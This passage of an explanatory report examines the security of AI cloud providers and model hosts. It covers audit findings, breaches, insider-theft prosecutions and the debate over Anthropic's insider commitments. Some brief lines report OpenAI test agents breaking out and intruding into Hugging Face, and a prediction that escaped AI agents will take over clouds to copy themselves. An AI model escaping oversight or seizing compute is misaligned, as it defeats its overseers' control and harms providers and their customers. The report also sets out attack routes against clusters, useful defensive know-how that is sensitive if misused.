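These providers had put each container inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of the virtual machine but not the physical server. To reach a neighbor, they would have had to break through the virtualization software, which they did not attempt. If the containers had run directly on the server, the same flaw would have given the testers control of the server and everything on it. The second layer doesn't guarantee safety, though, since the testers did break out of virtual machines on some other shared servers.

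Surprisingly, providers had not installed this important update. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of neoclouds automatically track new security bulletins, while the rest mostly update on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. That is slow, because attackers now exploit flaws much sooner after disclosure than they used to. The testers also recommend that cloud companies join an Nvidia program that warns them about flaws before they are made public.

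Hyperscalers also fall behind on updates. Microsoft's Azure passed all four checks in a comparison with an unnamed lower-rated provider, which failed them all. But Azure's Nvidia driver was too old in both types of cluster the testers examined.

### How providers reacted

The testers told each provider how to reproduce and fix the problems, and gave it 90 days. No deadline expired. The testers verified each fix themselves or received written confirmation of it, which is weaker evidence. The provider with the shared Kubernetes servers needed several reminders over a few months.

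When some providers responded slowly, argued or didn't respond at all, SemiAnalysis told their customers, prospective customers and investors about the problems. Few researchers who report flaws have that much influence, so these providers might respond more slowly to others.

The marketing team of the provider with the 532 visible endpoints twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the sentence about them, because it could harm the brand. The team also said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding. The requests make it fairly clear that the fault was real.

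Bug bounties are one sign of how seriously a company takes reports from outsiders. Nanos and colleagues compare them as follows.

| Company | What outside researchers get |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud and Azure | Top rewards of at least $100,000, and live hacking events with prize pools above $100,000 |
| Amazon's and Oracle's clouds | Published rules and some legal protection, but the testers think both companies are cheap |
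| Together, a neocloud | A paid program run through HackerOne, a bug bounty company |
| Other neoclouds | At best, a published address for reports |
| Nvidia, AMD and Intel | Paid programs |
| Dell and Supermicro, which make servers | A form for reports, but no reward |

Together is the only neocloud the testers know of that has a paid bug bounty program. Companies with such programs don't always pay researchers for their reports. According to Nanos and colleagues, after one researcher reported an attack, AMD changed its rules to exclude that type of attack and refused to pay the researcher $10,000.

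### What the ratings measure

The full ratings followed on September 23 in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which reviews 77 providers. It puts two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, in the top tier, Platinum. Three hyperscalers rank lower, with Google Cloud and Oracle in Gold and Azure in Silver alongside neoclouds such as Lambda and TensorWave. Only 19 providers earned a medal.

SemiAnalysis grades providers relative to their peers, and security is only one of its ten criteria, which also include price and availability. A provider could be among the best and still have worrying security if its peers are worse.

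The ratings also cover only managed clusters, in which the provider runs much of the software, and do not directly test the buildings. Nanos and colleagues describe their ideal reader as a founder with plenty of money who has never managed a fleet of servers. Frontier labs are experienced with servers and buy a different product, so CoreWeave's Platinum rating and TensorWave's Silver rating are weak evidence of how safe OpenAI's weights are.

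The audit is more useful than the tiers for comparing the security of hyperscalers and neoclouds. The testers write that the top cloud providers install updates with the same system they use to set up new clusters, while most neoclouds lack a good system. Together with the bounties, this suggests the largest clouds have better security routines, but it doesn't show that every cluster they run is safer.

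### How far to trust the audit

The 25 providers are not a random sample. Companies that agreed to a test presumably expected to do reasonably well, and those with the worst security may have declined. But an article about security failures will naturally focus on the most striking ones. Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases without counting how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so the "most" in their title is hard to check. They also don't name the worst offenders, so readers can't tell whether any of them works for a frontier lab.

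SemiAnalysis has commercial reasons to make security look important, since it sells data and research on this industry and alarming findings attract readers. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI labs will earn more than $50 billion from cyber defense in 2027 and notes that paying subscribers heard about the demand first. When the ratings began, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) wrote that they were not, and would not be, related to any client's payments. vCluster, which confirmed the Kubernetes case and helped with the repair, uses the ClusterMAX security criteria in its advertising because the criteria recommend its product.

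The reported failures are still fairly credible. The testers give technical details, one provider said it had repaired the fault, and vCluster had no obvious reason to invent a story about customers misusing its software. Other customers have had similar experiences. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in November that some "top" neoclouds he had spoken to lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Wendell evaluated several neoclouds and trusted only one with customers' work. That one was apparently Nebius, which has said that Databricks chose its platform.

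Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher whose company rents from neoclouds, responded to the August article in a post that Nanos and colleagues reproduce. He predicts that AI agents that escape human control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. An agent could do that on any poorly protected cluster with enough accelerators, even one that has never held a frontier lab's weights.

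### Two million baited prompts

The security company Dragos tested inference providers for leaks. These companies run models, often open ones, and charge for each request. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, led a team that hid bait in about two million prompts and waited for someone to use it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on November 19, reports the results.

The bait included passwords, web addresses and keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each piece appeared only in one prompt, sent to one provider, and nowhere else. If someone tried a key, the team knew which prompt had leaked and through which provider.

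The team sent the bait prompts between July and November and found intruders inside at least three providers, none of which had noticed them. The earliest break-in was in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest case, the intruder copied every request the team sent during several short periods in late October. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the intruder almost certainly copied those too.

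The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached any model, so the intruder must have been copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems, not from the machines running the models. This is a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't show that the intruder could access any weights.

Other leaks didn't require a break-in. On one marketplace, people who appeared to be working from home offered models at the lowest prices and kept the prompts that customers sent. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models between July and October. It also opened those in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention," a setting that is supposed to stop the prompt from being stored. Some prompts reached the lab through American companies that resell its models.

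OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many inference providers, responded three days after Dragos published by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is OpenRouter's term for a particular model at a particular provider. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). It plans to repeat such tests regularly, and an endpoint must pass a check before it gets the label back.

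Dragos sells security products, so it benefits from customers' worries, but OpenRouter took the findings seriously enough to drop three of its suppliers. The method probably misses a lot, because a thief who copies a prompt but never uses the bait goes undetected. It also can't detect stolen weights. The clearest lesson for frontier AI is that three companies failed to notice intruders, in at least one case for months. A lab would have reason to worry about any provider that monitored its systems so poorly, including November's other breached model hosts, such as Fireworks.

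### Why frontier labs take bare metal

Frontier labs avoid much of this risk by renting whole servers. Nanos and colleagues write that these labs rent bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero trust" and generally limit the neocloud's staff to read-only access.

The shared Kubernetes servers would not have exposed a lab that rented this way, because no other customer's containers would have run alongside the lab's. The lab would have been responsible for the old Nvidia toolkit. It can also keep its logs out of the provider's monitoring system. The findings about prompts have little bearing on a lab's own service, where requests go through the lab's software first, but they matter more when a cloud company sells the lab's model through the cloud company's service.

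Read-only access keeps the provider's staff from installing anything, but anyone who can read the weights can copy them. The restriction therefore protects the weights only if staff can read data such as temperatures and error reports, but not the server's memory or storage.

Some of the faults remain on bare metal, because the provider usually runs the BMCs and the network. An open management network could let another customer attack the lab's servers from beneath the operating system. A lab that rents an entire cluster may have the fast internal network to itself, in which case an unchanged default key would expose it to few outsiders. If it shares that network with other customers, it depends on the provider to set up the keys correctly.

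Bare metal also worsens a problem with Nvidia's BlueField network cards, which many AI servers contain. These cards are small computers with their own processors, memory and operating systems, and providers use them to keep customers' networks separate. By default, a card trusts whoever administers its server, which on bare metal is the customer the card is supposed to isolate.

The testers have checked for this at only a handful of providers, and found at least one server where a customer could reach the computer inside the card. A hostile customer with that access might be able to switch off the separation. They could also leave malicious software on the card, where it would survive even if the provider wiped the server's disk. If a lab rented that server next, the software would already be on the card when the lab loaded its weights.

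Providers can prevent this by switching the cards to a stricter mode and reinstalling the cards' software and firmware between customers. A lab can require both steps in its contract, but the provider's engineers have to carry them out on every server.

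## Incidents and prosecutions at clouds, model hosts and chipmakers

SemiAnalysis's testers stopped once they had proved that an attack would work, but real intruders and dishonest employees keep going. Publicly known cases give some idea of which security jobs could have stopped them.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. It doesn't treat this as proof of safety, and cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

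A model can leak without a break-in, so RAND's count of one or two irreversibly leaked models need not contradict this. The best-known example is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in early 2023 and someone posted online about a week later. No cloud provider's security team could have prevented that, because Meta had sent out the copies itself.

In October 2026, intruders reached "incomplete" models in some customers' accounts at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. The incident is the closest thing to a confirmed theft since December 2025. Fireworks is known mainly for serving open models, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody has said that the incomplete models came from a frontier lab.

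In September 2026, the labs complained to US authorities about a different kind of copying. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes how foreign companies use distillation, training cheaper models on the answers of American ones. A lab may be able to block a company that collects answers directly from its model, but it's harder to stop one that buys other people's conversations with the model. Cloud security can do little to prevent either method.

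The complaints are weak evidence that these rivals don't have the weights, since a company with a working copy of a model would have less reason to collect the model's answers. They provide almost no evidence about whether intelligence agencies have the weights, since an agency could steal a model and use it quietly.

### A key that Microsoft should have retired

The best-documented failure of a cloud provider's security is the theft of a Microsoft signing key. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a signed token that other services accept as proof of identity. Anyone with the signing key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

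In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a Microsoft key from 2016 to read email at 22 organizations. Microsoft had created the key for personal accounts, but a flaw in its software let tokens signed with the key open business and government mailboxes too. The intruders got into the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

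The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold only with its more expensive plans. The intruders had been reading mail for about a month when the alert went off. Victims without those logs were unlikely to notice the intrusion.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft's staff used to replace these keys by hand, but stopped after a replacement caused a large outage in 2021. They had not yet built an automatic system to replace the keys, or an alarm to warn them that an old key still worked. The board found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, and it called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

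Investigators never established how the intruders got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that a memory snapshot saved after a crash had contained the key, and that the intruders had found the snapshot through an engineer's account. Six months later, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not found a snapshot containing the key.

The engineers who run login systems and manage keys do work that few people would think of as AI security. They could have stopped this attack by retiring the key, keeping it in hardware that never releases it, or making business mailboxes reject tokens meant for personal accounts.

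The intruders wanted officials' email, and there is no public evidence that they accessed an AI model. However, if a lab relied on its provider's login and key-management systems, an intruder with a forged token for the lab's administrator could decrypt stored weights. The token would be much less useful against a lab that runs its own key service and sends keys only to machines with a valid attestation.

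#### The repairs

Microsoft started a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By September 2024, it said the program had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time.

In April 2025, Microsoft said it had moved the service that signs tokens for personal accounts into confidential virtual machines and was moving the one for business accounts. It now stores the signing keys in hardware security modules and replaces them automatically. It also said that the same standard software checked 90 percent of the business-account tokens for its own applications, which makes a flaw like the 2023 one less likely.

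These changes address the causes the board identified. But Microsoft is reporting on its own work, and its figures measure how much of that work it has finished, not how many attacks it has stopped.

Another break-in began in the same month as the program. A Russian intelligence group got in through an old test account that lacked two-factor login and read senior executives' email. Microsoft's own security team noticed this one after roughly seven weeks. Better key management wouldn't have helped, because the weakness was a forgotten account that someone needed to find and close.

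### Escorts who could not judge the work

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Government rules barred these engineers from handling sensitive data themselves, so "digital escorts" in the United States entered their commands for them. The escorts were US citizens with security clearances, but many knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage.

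The arrangement had lasted for nearly a decade. There is no public evidence that anyone abused it or took data, so it counts as a weakness, not a breach. Some people involved had warned Microsoft about the risk, but the company responded only after the news report. Within days, it said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud.

An escort who doesn't understand a command can't tell whether it is a repair or an attack. This matters for the SL5 standard, which also relies on cleared escorts. A clearance makes an escort less likely to be a spy, but the escort also needs enough skill to recognize suspicious actions. People with both are presumably scarce and expensive.

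Engineers can reduce this problem by designing cloud administrative tools that can't reach customer data, as Amazon says it has done with its Nitro System. It then matters less whether the escort understands each command.

### The engineer who copied Google's cluster designs

The most relevant criminal case for AI infrastructure concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to evidence at his trial, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google cloud account (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The material covered the design of Google's TPUs and the software that joins thousands of chips into one AI supercomputer, but it didn't include model weights.

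During this time, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. China Money Network reports that he later founded his own company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

Ding already had legitimate access to much of what he took, so stronger passwords would not have helped. According to the indictment, he avoided detection partly by changing the format of the material before uploading it. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, so the entry records falsely showed him in the United States.

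Google discovered the main theft at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. Its investigators searched the existing records of Ding's network activity and found the uploads only after Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Cloud companies now advertise for insider-threat engineers and investigators. Such staff could have caught him much earlier with an alert for large uploads to personal accounts, or by comparing his badge records with where he logged in.

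In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade-secret convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling.

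The acquittal makes the case weaker evidence of state espionage, but it should not reassure Google. If the theft really was disorganized and feeble, a careful thief with a state's help could probably have stayed hidden longer.

In October, the US government responded to the theft by imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). They include Ding's company, as well as the startup investor MiraclePlus and its funds. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

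### Other chip secrets

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over trade secrets from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. One of them had left TSMC for a supplier of chipmaking machines. Prosecutors say he got former colleagues to share details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process so that his new employer could win more orders. TSMC noticed unusual access to its files during routine monitoring and reported it to the authorities.

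In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three engineers in Silicon Valley with taking secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies, and sending some of them to Iran. The secrets concerned processors for phones, not AI accelerators, but the case shows that people steal the kind of knowledge a root of trust depends on. A thief who knows how a chip checks its firmware still has to find a flaw in those checks, but that knowledge may make the search much easier.

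The prosecutors say Google's monitoring caught one of the engineers in August 2023, and that Google cut off her access. They say the group later photographed computer screens instead of copying files. Software that detects large transfers would probably miss this. A company can still limit how many secrets each engineer can open, and its investigators can look for people who read documents they don't need.

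Stolen designs can help a rival build better chips and clusters, and so train its own models faster. The theft harms the chipmaker directly and frontier labs only indirectly.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder could read passwords and access keys that some customers had stored for testing their models. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the internal credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

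Later that month, intruders got into Fireworks again, through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. The provider had a security incident on October 23, and the next day the intruders used that incident to reach the machines, run their own program and obtain more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the number of files in the tens of thousands.

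*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected the October 24 breach the same day. The company took much longer to work out what the intruders had accessed. In its first notice, on October 9, it said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it said the early-October intruder had accessed account and billing information and, for a few accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models.

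"Incomplete" could mean that the models were still in training or that parts of the files were missing. A file missing many of its layers may be almost useless to a thief, unlike a checkpoint from late in training. 杨's Chinese wording suggests that training was unfinished, but Fireworks' own English statement is ambiguous.

#### How far the damage spread

Three customers have described what happened to them.

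| Customer | What the intruder reached | How the customer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's license details of nearly 7,900 people, in state filings by mid-November | Its AI provider told it on October 9 |
| Cursor, which makes coding software | Records of coding sessions, archived source code, some support data | Its own monitoring |
| Notion, which makes workplace software | AI chat transcripts from under 1 percent of workspaces | Fireworks told it in stages from November 2 |

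The Uber figure comes from *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026). Uber had built a separate area in the cloud for Fireworks, its AI provider, and the intruder entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials. David notes that Uber's alerts never went off. The intruder read the data on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials. If Fireworks' incident-response staff had immediately disabled every credential its customers had issued to it, the intruder might not have been able to read the Uber drivers' data.

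On November 2, Fireworks told Notion about data stolen in the breach, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion still disconnected its systems the next morning and then deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that Fireworks warned it on November 6 that real customer data might be involved, and confirmed the final list two days later. The deletion limited the risk of another theft but did not recover the data already taken.

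The damage spread furthest at Cursor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the intruder obtained a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks. The key gave access to a store of coding records, mostly from 2025, and a few of those records contained other credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The intruder used these to reach more of Cursor's internal tools. On October 29, the intruder used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it.

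Cursor kept the intruder out of the separate system it uses to ship its main product, and its list of stolen data includes no model weights. Cursor counts SpaceX's AI products among its own, so a breach at a relatively small model host affected a company closely tied to a frontier lab.

The three customers all point to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

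#### What the intruders wanted

Fireworks links the early October breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. These criminals run models on a victim's account and leave the victim with the bill. Google's security researchers have seen charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

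People who want free use of a model don't need its weights, so the intruders may have found the incomplete models by accident. Intruders who deliberately looked for weights might have taken more, so customers that train valuable models at a company like Fireworks still have reason to worry.

People who manage credentials and separate networks would have been the most useful in this case. Fireworks has since replaced the affected credentials, removed excess permissions and restricted the connections between its systems, 杨 reports. It has also moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. An engineer could have done much of this before October. But Fireworks' staff couldn't secure the outside cloud where the late October breach began. They could only limit what an intruder could reach from it.

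Frontier labs mostly run their main services on much larger clouds, under stricter arrangements. They can still have the same problem, because a provider may rent machines from another company or store credentials with its own suppliers.

### Who noticed, and what silence can mean

In several of these cases, someone outside the provider raised the alarm. The State Department caught the email intrusion, and a news organization forced Microsoft to change its escort program. Google's investigators learned where to look only after hearing about Ding's presentation. Model hosts must now also prepare for attacks by AI itself. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing broke into the model host Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), however, says the company detected that intrusion itself.

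Customers can catch intruders only if the provider gives them usable logs. After the 2023 email theft, Microsoft made more of its logs available at no extra cost. A lab that negotiates such access in its cloud contract can have its own staff watch for intruders alongside the provider's, and the provider's engineers have to make the logs complete enough to be useful.

None of these thefts required anyone to get past the guards at a data center. The guards may do their job well, or attackers may find it easier to steal credentials and recruit employees. This pattern is a poor reason to spend less on guards, because attackers might change their methods if the guards became worse.

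The public cases are a biased sample. US states require companies to report stolen personal data, which is why Uber had to count its affected drivers, but those laws don't cover model weights. Prosecutors can also charge a thief more easily if he stays in California, as Ding did, than if he works for an intelligence agency abroad. This fits the RAND experts' view that state attacks rarely become public.

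No theft of model weights has been confirmed. The labs and their providers may have protected the models well, but a victim may also have kept a theft secret, or a theft may have gone unnoticed. Close network monitoring makes an unnoticed theft less likely because the files are so large. But a provider that misses its intruders, like the three model hosts in Dragos's test, can honestly report that it knows of no theft.

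## Policies and laws: whether a lab's promises cover its providers' staff

Even if a lab knows of no theft, it has to decide which thieves to defend against. Anthropic publishes its decision in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic was probably violating the policy by running its models in other companies' data centers. The central question was whether the people who work in those data centers count as "insiders."

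### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time, required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For such models, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

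Anthropic listed the attackers its promise covered: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and states that attack many targets with known techniques. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from undiscovered flaws.

A footnote defines "basic" insiders as those with no access to the systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" insiders as those who have lasting access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders out of scope. It added this exclusion in May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

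Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, so its promise covered cloud environments in general. But Anthropic didn't say how it classified the cloud providers' own staff.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
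2. None of the exceptions applies to them. Their employees aren't Anthropic's insiders, and they wouldn't need a state's backing or a new kind of attack. If Amazon and Google were among the ten or so excluded groups, too many other organizations would qualify as well.
3. Weights that need ASL-3 protection are in these companies' ordinary data centers.
4. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers. For example, it could alter the access logs, or secretly have a new copy of Claude set up on a different machine.
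5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running server without much difficulty.
6. Anthropic is therefore probably breaking its policy.

Anthropic's wording clearly puts corporate espionage teams in scope. There is also good evidence that Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists all three companies' services as places where customers can use Claude Opus 4.6, a model that needs ASL-3 protection. The only models the report places in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds are versions for national-security customers. Habryka inferred that Claude runs on all three clouds from the many regions where customers could use it, but this doesn't prove that any particular site holds the weights, because a cloud can forward requests to another region.

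Habryka's claim about physical access is more of a guess. He thought Anthropic probably had no cameras at these sites and no tamper-proof record of who had touched the servers. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't check this. Anthropic has since advertised for people to inspect its own sites and colocation sites, but those jobs may not let it see inside a hyperscaler's ordinary data center.

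Laboratory work partly supports the claim that a team could extract the weights. TEE.fail broke the protection on Intel and AMD processors but didn't read the memory inside an accelerator. A hostile cloud company would have more options than the researchers did, because it runs the whole site. Habryka also cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which describes protections that most data centers lacked, and inferred that Anthropic's providers lacked some of them too. This inference is plausible, but a company can recommend a protection that it already has.

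### Three meanings of "insider"

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant even a senior executive at a cloud company couldn't get the weights. According to Habryka, Clinton answered by email that the May 2025 change had dealt with this concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

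Clinton's two statements are compatible. Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere if it never promised that the standard would protect against cloud providers' staff.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft until AI became far more capable. With models at this level, he mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he didn't think a theft by a cloud company would add much to that danger.

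Karnofsky supported his reading with a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He thought it natural to group together everyone with authorized access. Habryka had discussed the policy with between five and 15 people, many of whom knew something about security, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He estimated that it would mean 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers expected.

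Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. But the policy refers to access to the *systems* that process the weights. A technician who repairs a server may have access to the system without permission to read anything on it. Karnofsky later acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves and didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

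Whether Anthropic had promised protection against a particular person therefore depends on the definition of "insider."

| Possible thief | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders | Anyone with access to the servers is an insider | Anyone authorized to access the weights is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with authorized access to weights | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Cloud technician who repairs the servers | Promise applies if the technician works for a listed group | No promise | Promise applies if the technician works for a listed group |
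| Cloud executive who orders a theft | Promise applies | No promise if the executive can get access | Promise applies unless the executive has authorization |

The wording of the policy favors Habryka's definition. The footnote on insiders explains the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. Anthropic also justified the May 2025 exclusion partly by the small number of "employees" who might be capable of stealing a model, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Karnofsky's definition has some basis, since security specialists sometimes count contractors and suppliers as insiders, but few readers could have inferred it from the policy.

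Karnofsky's clarification also weakened Anthropic's defense. If only people with authorized access to the weights are exempt, Anthropic did promise protection against a corporate spy who can reach the servers but isn't authorized to access the weights. Karnofsky guessed, though not confidently, that stealing the weights would be quite difficult for such a spy, while Habryka thought it would be fairly easy. Their disagreement had narrowed to how well an ordinary data center protects weights from its own operator, which neither could settle in public.

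### How likely is a theft by a cloud company?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. A company without a capable team is unlikely to think an attempt worthwhile, so the 6 percent may already account for capability, and multiplying the two numbers to get 3 percent would probably be a mistake. No attempt has become public since then, but this is only weak evidence that nobody tried, since a successful thief would keep quiet.

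Habryka compared the possible scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where a large company took an enormous legal risk for commercial advantage. A cloud company would risk even more, because its customers pay it to keep their data safe. Amazon would also be stealing from a company it partly owns. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Amazon's earlier investment in Anthropic at $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more promised in April 2026. Habryka's estimate doesn't include SpaceX, a newer Anthropic supplier, which has a stronger motive than Amazon or Microsoft because it also competes directly with Anthropic.

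A more ordinary danger may be that an outside criminal breaks in because a provider's security is weak. Habryka suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centers were easier to attack than Amazon's or Google's, and that hosting Claude at Microsoft would let less capable attackers reach the weights. However "insider" is defined, Anthropic's promise covered organized criminal groups whichever company's network they came through, so it depended partly on the everyday work of its providers' security staff.

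Habryka objected mainly to the gap between Anthropic's policy and what the company did. He didn't consider its use of these clouds especially reckless, and he thought its security promises had always been unrealistically ambitious. He suggested an explicit exception for major cloud companies or, failing that, a clear definition of "insider."

### What Anthropic says now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new policy, which Anthropic calls a "voluntary framework", separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone.

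The rewrite didn't settle whether Anthropic's promises cover its providers' staff. In its risk report from the same month, Anthropic still included corporate espionage among the threats it protects against and still excluded sophisticated insiders. It defined sophisticated insiders in almost the same words as before, as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights, but didn't say whether a provider's employee can be one.

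The report's ten main security controls mostly restrict people who come in through Anthropic's own accounts and devices. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, only approved software can run on employees' computers, and the most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. None of these would stop a technician who attaches a device to a server. Limits on how fast data can leave would help against theft over the network, but not against a thief who carries the data out on a disk. The control that stops anyone from saving weights to storage outside Anthropic's secure area relies on the cloud provider's own system for enforcing rules.

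By August, Anthropic was more open about the providers. Its second risk report warned that attackers gain new openings as computing capacity comes online at companies whose security varies in maturity, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic also admitted that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls, so readers can't tell whether any of those caveats concern cloud providers.

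Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, makes more ambitious recommendations for future AI. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4. It also wants protection from malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a lab's chief executive. At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing that resists physical attacks, which would also protect weights from a provider's technicians.

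However, Anthropic adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a lab could follow the recommendation without defending against theft that either company ordered, though a dishonest technician acting alone would still be a threat.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. It lists measures such as layered defenses, strict access management and checks on suppliers. These could all apply to a cloud company, but OpenAI gives no separate rule for the people who run its servers at Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave.

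The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its recommendations to RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4, which does cover them, for models that could automate AI research. Most of the people who maintain DeepMind's servers work for Google, so they are company insiders under any of the definitions in the Anthropic dispute. DeepMind therefore avoids much of Anthropic's problem, though Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX.

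### Who is legally answerable?

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws mainly regulate the companies that develop models.

#### California

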